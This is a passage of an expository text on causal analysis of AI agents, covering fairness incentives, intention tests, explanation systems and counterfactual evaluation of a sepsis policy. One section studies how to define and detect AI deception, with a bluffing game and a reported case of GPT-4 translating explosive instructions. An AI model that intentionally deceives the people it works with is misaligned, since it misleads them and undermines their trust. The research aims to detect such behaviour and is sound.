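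The first step is to delete the arrows into the decision from observations that can't help, meaning those that carry no further information about the utility once we know the decision and the agent's other observations. Gender's only arrow goes to the predicted grade, so once we know the school and the prediction, knowing gender doesn't help us estimate how accurate the prediction will be, and we delete that arrow. We keep the arrow from high school because high school affects the real grade through education and so helps the predictor.

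The second step is to look for a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing forwards, from the variable to the decision. Race still has one, through high school, but gender no longer does. Every optimal predictor may therefore have to respond to race, but at least one can ignore gender.

The theorem behind the procedure is that a response incentive on X is possible if and only if such a path remains. "Possible" means that some set of equations fitting the diagram produces one. So there is no response incentive without a path, whatever the equations are, but a remaining path doesn't guarantee one. For example, if students from North and South got the same average grade, the path from race would remain, but the best predictor would give everyone the same prediction.

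Everitt and colleagues consider the obvious way to remove the path, which is to stop giving the predictor the high school as an input. This eliminates the response incentive on race but makes the predictor much less accurate in this example. The only remaining input is gender, which doesn't help predict grades, so the best the predictor can do is give every applicant the same grade. The redesign is also fragile, because if the predictor later gained access to race, or to something correlated with it, using that information would improve its accuracy. In the original design, race would have added nothing, because the predictor already had the school as an input.

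### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness in 2017 that Everitt and colleagues connect to response incentives. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if, for every decision d, every set of observations o that the agent might have, and all values a and a′ of the attribute,

P(D_{a′} = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

In words, among people with a given attribute and given observations, changing the attribute would leave the probability of each decision the same.

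A student in group 1 attends South and has a predicted grade of 60. Abduction narrows U to the six values from 5 to 10. If the student had been in group 0, they would have gone to North for three of those values: 5, 6 and 7. The probability that their predicted grade would have been 80 is therefore 1/2. The probability that it actually was 80 is 0, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

The figure of 1/2 depends on the invented equations. If we knew only that 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 attend South, the range formula from the file-clearing example would only place the probability between 1/2 and 1. It is easier to establish whether any student's prediction responds to race than how often this happens. If race is unrelated to the noise, a difference in attendance rates means that some students would have gone to a different school had their race been different. Equal rates would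 not rule this out, since changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. This separates unfairness that the objective encourages from unfairness that is merely possible. For example, a predictor with gender as an input could treat men and women differently, even though doing so would not make it more accurate.

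### What the diagram leaves out

The criterion doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the invented example, race changes the average prediction by 6 points, because 30% of students would switch schools and the schools differ by 20 points. If the schools differed by a tenth of a point, the diagram and the response incentive would be the same, but the average effect would be 0.03 points.

The criterion also does not describe a suboptimal predictor. A trained program might learn a chance correlation between gender and grades in its training data and respond to gender, although the objective gives it no incentive to do so. The maze agent that followed the floor instead of the pill had a similar fault. To find out what a particular program does, someone has to change its inputs and run it.

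The arrows in the diagram also have to be right. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is easier than usual when people have designed the agent and its objective, since many of the arrows follow from the design. The design can show what the predictor observes, but not whether race affects which school a student attends.

### Keeping the agent or letting it adapt

So far the policy has stayed the same while something else changed. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that response incentives concern changes that the agent cannot adapt its policy to. One could instead change the environment and let the agent adapt, for example by retraining it.

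The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same predictor. Suppose South improves until its students also average 80 at university. If the university keeps the old predictor, it still predicts 60 for students from South, and a student with U = 6 would still gain 20 points by belonging to group 0. If the university retrains the predictor on the new grades, it predicts 80 for everyone, and race makes no difference. Anyone asking whether race would still matter if the schools were equally good therefore has to specify whether the predictor would be retrained.

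*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls a change post-policy if the agents have already fixed their policies and pre-policy if they can take the change into account. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose, rather than the order of events. It also matters when one agent's behaviour is changed and a different agent adapts. In the paper's example, half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and an automated hiring system observes only whether a worker went to university. A job gives a worker 5 units of utility, while going to university takes away 1 from a hard worker and 2 from a lazy one. In one stable situation, nobody goes to university and the system would reject anyone who did. If the government forced everyone to go and the system stayed the same, the average worker would get −1.5. If the system could adapt,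 it would hire everyone, because hiring a random worker is better for the firm than rejecting one, and the average worker would get 3.5. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases in which each agent knows about only some of the changes.

### What counts as an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is very good at stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

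Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse goes right and finds it 70% of the time. Suppose that probability drops to 0.1. A mouse that keeps going right finds the cheese only 30% of the time, while one that learns of the change and goes left still finds it 70% of the time. The switch is evidence that the mouse chooses its direction because of the cheese.

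Further changes show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the slipperiness of the ice would no longer affect its decision, so position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such tests to find the decisions and utilities in a system, provided that the agents adapt optimally and the experimenter can make all the necessary changes.

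The definition excludes many things people call agents. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, and most game-playing programs stop learning once their training ends. Kenton and colleagues accept this, but say the system can be considered together with the process that created it. The designers would have built a different thermostat for a different heater, and training in a changed game would have produced a different program. On this view, the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, and so is the training process, although the finished program usually isn't. This answer is coherent, but an investigator who has only the finished program may be unable to apply the test. The difficulty is smaller for language models, which can often adapt to a change described in the prompt.

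Kenton and colleagues also used adaptation to question an earlier conclusion about recommendation systems. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding such a system for the clicks that a user model predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But a user model trained on past clicks may already reflect how recommendations change people's opinions. A change in how people react would then alter the user model and, after retraining, the recommendations. The original diagram fits both this version and the safe one that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind.

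### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by asking what an agent would do if it were going to get a certain outcome anyway. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

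The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. The condition is that π̂ would have at least as high an expected utility as π actually has if a set of outcomes Y were held at the values they would have taken under π. Y must also contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects like the car. This definition uses the agent's own view of the world, which outsiders rarely know, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural one, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

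They apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. An agent trained on that layout kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, which suggests that it intended to get the coin. Here too, the verdict depends on what is allowed to adapt to the change. Retraining the first agent with the coin in new places would probably change its behaviour, so one might attribute to the training process an intention that the trained agent lacks.

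Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

Ward and colleagues report a case that is a problem for the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone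 to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the explosive. An experimenter could separate these two changes by naming the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the original refusal would be poor evidence of intention.

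### Deception

Ward and colleagues had already used intention to define deception in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition, under which agent S deceives agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S doesn't believe it. The paper also defines belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true and would have acted differently had it seen that the claim was false.

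A game between S and T illustrates this. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. T can't see which, and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T attacks only if S retreats, so the best policy for S is to always defend.

| Policy of S | Expected points |
|---|---|
| always defend | 2.9 |
| defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 |
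| defend if strong, retreat if weak, with T guaranteed not to attack | 3.0 |

All three conditions hold. Bluffing is better for S than the honest policy, but the honest policy would be better if T were never going to attack, so S bluffs in order to prevent an attack. When S is weak, T doesn't attack but would have if it had seen that S was weak, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S doesn't count as believing this, because it would defend whichever type it saw.

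Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to inferring deceit from outputs. Suppose a program tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then hides the fact, but it never chooses the false report because of its effect on anyone. The definition from Ward and colleagues can exclude this case because it requires an intention to influence the listener, as well as a false statement and a misled listener. The second coin would land the same way if the listener's reaction were guaranteed, so the program has no such intention and doesn't deceive under that definition.

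The definition does not address where a deceptive strategy comes from, which is another of Shkolnikov's concerns. A language model may mislead people because its prompt gave it a role that calls for lying, or because it learned the pattern from its training data. In either case, it could pass every test for intention and deception. To find out whether the strategy came from the prompt, an investigator has to change the prompt and see whether the deception stops.

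## A game player and a driving system asked why they did not act otherwise

In the tests so far, a researcher chose a variable to change and watched what the agent did. Someone who asks a machine "why did you do that?" usually starts with a different action in mind and wants to know what would have led to it. A passenger whose car has just changed lanes may wonder why it didn't go straight. A good answer names something, such as a slow car ahead, without which the car would have gone straight. Several research groups have built systems that answer such questions automatically. The systems differ mainly in whether they analyse the agent's own program, a simulation of it, or a separate model of the world it acts in.

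### Why this rather than that

A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks are where the money is. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, takes the story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel to show that a why-question can have different meanings, depending on which alternative the asker has in mind.

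Miller calls what happened the fact (P) and the alternative the foil (Q). People ask why P happened rather than Q, even if they leave Q unsaid. The foil is often what they expected, so it shows what they don't understand. It also shortens the answer, because the explainer can skip every cause the fact and the foil share. The philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition requires an explanation to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

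Miller illustrates this with a program that classifies images of small animals. It labels an image a bee if the animal has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, but it has two wings and no stinger. All five features help explain why the program chose "bee", but only the stinger and the number of wings explain why it chose "bee" rather than "fly".

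In Miller's formal version, the answer is a pair of settings of the same variables, X = x and X = y. The first is part of a cause of the fact, and the second is part of a cause of the foil in some other situation that the model allows. Each variable in X must have a different value in the two settings, and X includes as many variables as these conditions allow. In the example, the pair is "stinger, four wings" and "no stinger, two wings". Forcing both variables to their second values makes the program answer "fly". Forcing only the number of wings to two makes it answer "unknown", because no animal in its table has a stinger and two wings.

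Miller separates these questions from questions about two events that both happened, such as why a program gave one diagnosis today and another last week for a similar patient. Clinicians in one intensive care study wanted this kind of comparison, but Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that provided it. The systems below deal with alternatives that never happened.

### A StarCraft player

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues answered "why not?" questions about an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent can build a supply depot or barracks, train a unit, or attack. It was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model of how the game works.

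The researchers therefore supplied a model themselves. They drew a graph of nine variables, including the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and units, and labelled each arrow with an action. For example, the arrows from depots and barracks to units are labelled "train a unit", because depots and barracks only affect the number of units when the agent trains one. A variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it.

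The graph shows which variables affect which others, but not by how much. To estimate the size of each effect, the researchers recorded the game's state before and after each of the agent's moves during training, and fitted regression equations to these records. A move that built a depot updated only the equation for building depots.

To explain why the agent built a depot, the method follows the arrows from that action to the end of the graph: more depots allow more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. For longer chains, the explanation keeps only the first and last links. To explain why the agent didn't build barracks instead, the method compares two states:

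| | Depots | Barracks | Units | Enemy units destroyed | Enemy buildings destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| State in which barracks would be the choice | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs, so the explanation is about depots. A template turns it into a sentence saying roughly that building a depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, since the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence leaves out the most informative part, that the agent had one depot and the best number according to the model was three.

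The example doesn't quite follow the paper's definition, under which only the consequences of building barracks should get new values. The number of depots isn't one of those consequences. The 3 seems to be the best number in this situation according to the learned equations.

A bigger problem is that the model has equations for what each action does but none for how the agent chooses one. The neural network that makes the choice is outside the model. Madumal and colleagues instead assume that the agent tries to follow the best policy and takes whichever action corrects the largest shortfall. The claim that it would have built barracks if it had had three depots is therefore about an imaginary player who reasons along the arrows of the graph. The real network might respond to something else. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses the same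 kind of model, describes the causal relationships as part of the agent's knowledge about the world, but a model-free agent need not have that knowledge. A direct check would be to change the number of depots in the network's input from 1 to 3 and see which action it picks.

The researchers checked the learned equations indirectly, by using them to predict the agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft. In five other standard tasks, accuracy ranged from 56% to 86%, depending on the task and the type of regression. Accurate predictions are reassuring, but they don't show that the reasons are right. In the T-shaped maze, for example, anyone who assumed the agent was following the pill would have predicted its turns almost perfectly until somebody moved the pill.

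The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people. They recruited 120 participants online and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. One group got no explanations, and another got simple statements about which variable an action was likely to increase. The third got short causal explanations, and the fourth got more detailed ones. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

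| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| none | 8.53 |
| relevant variable | 8.97 |
| causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| causal, shorter | 10.90 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned little from watching. Participants given the shorter causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanations (p = 0.006) and those given the relevant-variable statements (p = 0.034). They got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, compared with 4.2 for the group without explanations. Participants given the detailed version did not score significantly higher than either of those two groups.

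On a scale from 1 to 5, participants also rated the shorter causal explanations about 0.7 to 1 point higher than the relevant-variable statements for being satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent and how much they trusted it did not differ significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If so, the lack of an effect on trust is not a failure, since explaining a bad player's actions well shouldn't make people trust it more.

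### Questioning the car's own program

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, avoid a separate model by analysing the program that makes the decisions. Their tool, soid, needs the program's code and a log of what the program perceived. An investigator can ask three kinds of question with it:

- Did the program act in a certain way?
- Might it have done so in at least one case within a stated range?
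- Would it have done so in every case within that range?

The last two leave out the actual case so that what really happened can't settle them. Running the program on many examples could answer "might" with a yes, but it could rarely answer "would", because a nearby car's range of possible positions contains far too many values to try. Soid therefore uses symbolic execution to turn the program into logic. It runs the program with symbols in place of the unknown inputs, follows every branch the inputs could lead to, and records the conditions for each.

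Suppose the file-clearing agent were a simple program with three possible paths:

- If there is a warning, keep the folder.
- If there is no warning and someone opened the folder in the last 90 days, keep it.
- If there is no warning and nobody has opened the folder for more than 90 days, delete it.

The program deleted a folder that nobody had opened for 200 days, and an investigator wants to know whether it would have done the same for every number of days from 100 to 300. A solver, which is software that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, checks whether the program could have kept the folder for any number of days in that range without a warning. The first path that keeps the folder requires a warning and the second requires 90 days or less, so the program would have deleted the folder across the whole range. If the range started at 50 days, the solver would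 find an exception, such as 75 days, and report it to the investigator.

In symbols, let φ be the stated range, F the actual case, Π the conditions for all the program's paths and β the behaviour in question. The program would have done β if

φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ ¬β

has no solution. It might have done β if φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β has at least one. Neither answer shows how common the behaviour is in the range, since a single odd case is enough to turn a "would" into a no.

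The paper's main example is a simulated crash. A self-driving car reached a junction where another car had the right of way but was signalling a right turn. The self-driving car moved forward, the other car went straight on, and they collided. Judson and colleagues consider whether the self-driving car reasonably relied on the signal, impatiently ignored the risk, or was looking for a chance to crash. They trained a car for each explanation, using different rewards. The standard car lost points for crashing, the impatient car earned points only for speed, and the pathological car earned most of its points by crashing. All three moved forward in the original scene, so an investigator couldn't tell them apart from the log alone.

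| Car | Might it have stayed still if the signal had been different? | Might it have stayed still if the other car's position had also been different? |
|---|---|---|
| standard | yes | yes |
| impatient | no | no |
| pathological | no | yes |

The first question separates the standard car from the other two, and the second separates the pathological car from the impatient one. In its original, more specific form, the second question was whether the self-driving car, if it had arrived first and the other car hadn't been signalling, would have waited as if to lure the other car into its path. The researchers expected a reasonable car not to wait. The test they ran also let the signal vary, so the standard car's "yes" in the last column may be due to the signal alone.

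These answers show with certainty how the program would behave, but the car's purpose is still a matter of interpretation. An investigator of a real crash wouldn't know that there were only three possibilities, and a car might stay still in some positions for reasons unrelated to causing crashes. Soid also keeps the surroundings fixed after the chosen moment, so it can show that a car would have waited but not that waiting would have prevented the collision.

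Analysing the whole program can reveal faults that testing only the decision-making part would miss. In a second example, a program assessed health risks with a correct decision tree, but it expected metric measurements and received pounds and inches. It therefore calculated a body mass index that was far too low and classified a patient as low risk. Soid confirmed in about four seconds that some other weight would have led to a high-risk result.

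Soid works only for deterministic programs, in which the logged inputs leave no unknown noise. It doesn't yet support deep neural networks. It also takes much longer when a number is allowed to vary over a range. Questions about the turn signal took about 8 seconds each, while those that also let the other car's position vary took 2 to 5 minutes, even though the junction was simple.

### Simulating different traffic

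*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method for explaining the decisions of a self-driving car among other vehicles. CEMA needs a simulator instead of readable code. In the paper's first scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA goes back to a point before the lane change and simulates 100 continuations. It varies the other vehicles' destinations and routes at random, in line with the car's predictions about them. The car changes lanes in only some of the continuations.

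CEMA uses these simulations to produce two rankings. To rank the purposes of the lane change, it compares the car's average results, such as travel time, comfort and collisions, with and without the change. To rank the causes in the surrounding traffic, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from simple descriptions of what each vehicle did, such as "slower than us" or "turns right". The descriptions with the largest weights become the explanation. A passenger who asks why the car will change lanes learns that this will shorten the trip. If the passenger then asks why, the answer is that the other vehicle will be slower.

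This is what we call resampling from a saved point here. It shows how often the car would change lanes in various kinds of traffic, but it doesn't use the car's actual lane change as evidence about the noise in the original run. It also doesn't change one thing at a time. A vehicle that is about to turn right also brakes and becomes slower than the car behind it. The regression has to divide the combined effect among these three features, and its weights don't show whether the car would still have changed lanes if the vehicle had slowed down without turning.

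Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenarios for which the driving system's developers had already published explanations, and the main causes it identified matched the developers'. They still matched when the researchers enlarged the first scenario to 20 vehicles, which produced 180 descriptions, most of them irrelevant. The most important causes also stayed the same when the researchers ran far fewer than 100 simulations and when they made the predictions about other vehicles less accurate.

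For the user study, 54 people wrote their own explanations of the car's behaviour. Another 200 then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers didn't mark which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points, which was significant.

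Half of the 200 participants answered questions about trust before reading the explanations, and half afterwards. Trust was low overall, though 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but significant difference. That group had read both kinds of explanation, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA alone. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have been more trusting to begin with. Some participants said they would prefer a more cautious car, which is an objection to the driving rather than the explanations.

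### Planners and behaviour trees

Some agents calculate their actions from an explicit list of states, rewards and probabilities, which computer scientists call a Markov decision process. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, turn this calculation itself into a structural causal model. The value of a state s is

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

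where T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward for this step, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Every T, R and V becomes a variable that an investigator can change, so the explanation of a choice can refer to rewards, to risks or to what the agent expected later.

Nashed and colleagues use a separate model, in which the policy stays fixed, for explanations that refer to the current situation, such as whether a truck is in the way. When someone changes a reward or a probability instead, the planner works out a new policy. This is like the difference between keeping the grade predictor and retraining it, and the two kinds of explanation can differ in the same way.

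They also score how much each cause contributed. The responsibility of a cause is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that have to change before changing the cause makes a difference. Suppose a car waits behind a truck whenever there is oncoming traffic or a solid line forbids overtaking, and both are present. Removing the traffic makes the car overtake only if the line is removed too, so k is 1 and the traffic's responsibility is 1/2. Asking only whether the car would have overtaken without the traffic gives the answer no, which suggests that the traffic didn't matter.

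The exact method checks too many combinations of variables to be practical for large problems, so the researchers developed an approximate version called MeanRESP. Participants in a user study preferred the causal explanations to those from existing methods that rely on rules of thumb. Nashed and colleagues criticise the StarCraft method for requiring a limited set of distinct actions and a causal graph that is known in advance and whose chains end.

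*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) studies robots whose decisions follow a behaviour tree, a branching plan whose end points check conditions or carry out actions. Some branching points run their branches in order until one fails, and others run them until one succeeds. Much of the causal model can therefore come directly from the tree. For example, the equation for whether a fallback branch runs is whether the branch before it failed. The developers add what they know about the surroundings, such as which variables affect a user's frustration.

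In their example, a robot runs a memory exercise and ends it after the user makes a mistake. A caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence. The method restores the recorded state, sets one earlier variable at a time to other values, and recalculates everything that depends on it. If no single change makes the robot repeat the sequence, the method tries pairs, then larger sets up to a limit. Here one change is enough, because the user's frustration was 0.8 and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. If the caregiver then asks why the frustration was 0.8, the method searches the robot's earlier records. Finding the one step at which a long task went wrong is harder, because later steps can make up for a mistake or add to it.

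Recalculating what depends on the changed variable avoids a weakness of the loan example, in which the applicant's income rose but their savings stayed the same. The result is only as good as the developers' knowledge of these dependencies, and the method requires the robot's decisions to be deterministic. Love and colleagues contrast their method with asking a language model to explain a behaviour tree. The language model can answer in ordinary conversation, but its answer is not guaranteed to match how the tree selects actions. In an earlier user study by another group, people found such explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones.

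### What each method needs

| Method | What the investigator needs | What the answer is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | a hand-drawn causal graph and records of play | learned effects of the agent's actions |
| Judson and colleagues | source code and logs of a deterministic program | every path through the program |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | a simulator that can predict other agents | what tends to go with the action |
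| Nashed and colleagues | the planner's states, rewards and probabilities | the calculation of the policy |
| Love and colleagues | the behaviour tree, its records and knowledge of the surroundings | forced changes to earlier variables |

When an investigator has access to a short deterministic program, soid gives the strongest answers, because they cover every case in the range. For an agent built on a large neural network, the investigator is more likely to have a simulator, which gives rates and rankings instead of proofs. An investigator with neither can only reason from how similar agents behave, as with the agent in the two rooms.

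An explanation of the form "it did P rather than Q because of Y" can be tested by forcing Y to its other value and checking whether the agent does Q. Soid and the behaviour-tree method run this check as part of finding the answer. CEMA and the StarCraft method don't, so an investigator who relies on their explanations should run the check separately on the actual agent.

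## A sepsis treatment policy replayed on past patients

A hospital considering a program for choosing treatments cannot rerun a past patient's treatment, so it has to judge the program from its records. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed asking what would have happened to each past patient if the program had chosen the treatments, so that faults in the program could be found before anyone used it. The answers depend on an assumption about chance that no data can test, and later researchers have worked out how much the assumption affects them.

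### A policy that looked better than the doctors

Oberst and Sontag tried the idea on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their simulator tracks four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, a doctor can give antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), mechanical ventilation, or any combination. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are out of range at once, and is discharged if all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. Discharge scores 1, death scores −1, and a patient still in hospital after 20 steps scores 0.

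Simulated doctors who knew the simulator's true probabilities treated 1,000 patients, choosing the best treatment except for a random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, counted how often each remaining state followed each treatment, and computed the best policy from those counts. They expected this policy to do badly because it was based on few patients and incomplete records. They repeated the process 100 times.

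| Policy and how its score was obtained | Average score |
|---|---|
| doctors, from the records | 0.31 |
| new policy, estimated by reweighting the records | 0.61 |
| new policy, estimated by simulating from the counts | 0.81 |
| new policy, actual result in the simulator | −0.27 |

The reweighting method gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Its estimates varied so widely, from −0.42 to 0.99, that a careful analyst wouldn't have relied on them. The estimates from the counts were more misleading because 95% of them fell in a narrower range, between 0.57 and 0.96. Hidden glucose was only part of the problem, since the new policy still scored only −0.19 when the researchers restored the deleted variables. This may be because 1,000 patients are too few to learn about 1,440 possible states.

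Oberst and Sontag then simulated how individual patients would have responded to the new policy's treatments. For each recorded change in a patient's state, they inferred the noise that could have produced it and reused that noise in the simulation. The simulated course matches the real one until the policy's treatment differs from the doctors'.

On average, these counterfactuals were about as optimistic as the simulations from the counts, because averaging the counterfactual results over all past patients gives the model's overall prediction. The two answers for the file-clearing agent averaged to its experimental rate in the same way. But the counterfactuals also show which patients the predicted improvement comes from.

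The researchers drew five counterfactual courses per patient and took the most common result. According to the model, about 10% of the patients had died but would have gone home under the new policy. A doctor can check such a claim against the patient's chart. For one of these patients, all five counterfactual courses ended in discharge, although the chart showed dangerously low glucose at several points where the policy would have stopped treatment. The model had no glucose data and had learned only that patients usually go home when the other three signs are normal and treatment stops. The doctors could see glucose, so they may have tended to stop treatment when stopping was safe, which would make the link between stopping treatment and going home look even stronger in the records.

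The counterfactual for this patient was therefore wrong, but it led to a chart where a doctor could spot the mistake, which the average score of 0.81 did not do. The method depends on a reviewer being able to find the missing information.

### Why the records allow many answers

Even a model with the right probabilities would leave a problem. In an invented example, a patient received a treatment and stayed stable, and a doctor wonders what would have happened under the alternative.

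| Outcome | Probability under the treatment given, p | Probability under the alternative, q |
|---|---|---|
| death | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| stable | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| discharge | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Without further assumptions, the range formula from the file-clearing example bounds the probability that this patient would also have been stable under the alternative. The lower bound is (0.5 + 0.4 − 1)/0.5, which is negative and so becomes 0, and the upper bound is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

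Suppose that of 100 such patients, 50 are stable under the treatment given, 30 go home and 20 die, and that 40 would be stable under the alternative. If all 40 are among the 50 stable patients, the answer is 40/50, or 0.8. But the 40 could be the 30 who went home and 10 of the 20 who died. All 50 stable patients would then have gone home under the alternative, and the answer would be 0.

Oberst and Sontag illustrate the difficulty with a mechanism that uses a single random number per patient. The outcomes sit end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and the patient's outcome is the one whose segment contains the number. If the order is death, stable, discharge, a stable patient's number lies between 0.2 and 0.7. Under the alternative, "stable" covers 0.1 to 0.5, so the patient would have stayed stable with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and otherwise been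 discharged. If the order is instead stable, death, discharge, the patient would have stayed stable with probability 0.8 and died with probability 0.2.

That last result is hard to believe, because a fifth of the stable patients would have died from the alternative even though it halves the risk of death. But as with the two coin models, no trial could rule the result out.

### Counterfactual stability

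Oberst and Sontag therefore add an assumption called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and let p and q be the probabilities under the actual and alternative treatments. The outcome could have been j instead only if

q_j / q_i > p_j / p_i

In words, the outcome changes to another only if the other has become more likely relative to the one that occurred.

In the example, the alternative multiplies the probability of death by 0.5, of staying stable by 0.8 and of discharge by about 1.67. Under the stability condition, a patient's outcome can only change to one with a larger multiplier. A patient who stayed stable might have gone home but wouldn't have died, and a patient who went home would still have gone home.

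The 30 patients out of 100 who went home therefore account for 30 of the 50 discharges under the alternative, which leaves 20 for everyone else. At most 20 of the 50 stable patients would have gone home, so at least 30 would have stayed stable. This gives a lower limit of 30/50 = 0.6. The upper limit is still 0.8.

With only two outcomes, as in the file-clearing example, stability amounts to assuming that a warning never causes a deletion, which was enough to fix the answer at 2/7. Stability usually leaves a range of possible answers when there are three or more outcomes.

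### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single number, Oberst and Sontag assume a mechanism in which each outcome gets its own random number g from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome's score is log p + g, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. The Gumbel distribution ensures that each outcome occurs with probability exactly p. To answer a counterfactual query, they keep the random numbers and replace p with q.

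For one possible set of random numbers, the scores are:

| Outcome | g | Score under the treatment given | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| death | 0.1 | −1.51 | −2.20 |
| stable | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| discharge | 0.9 | −0.30 | 0.21 |

This patient stays stable under the treatment given and would have gone home under the alternative. Other sets of random numbers that keep the patient stable under the treatment given would also have kept them stable under the alternative.

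We can work out how common each kind is. Let E = e^(−g) for each outcome. These E's follow the standard exponential distribution, and the highest log p + g belongs to the outcome with the smallest E/p. So "stable" beats another outcome j under both treatments if E_j is greater than E_stable times the larger of p_j/p_stable and q_j/q_stable. For death, the larger ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For discharge, it is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. For independent exponential variables, the probability that both conditions hold is 1 divided by 1 plus these ratios:

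P(stable under both) = 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 1.25) ≈ 0.377

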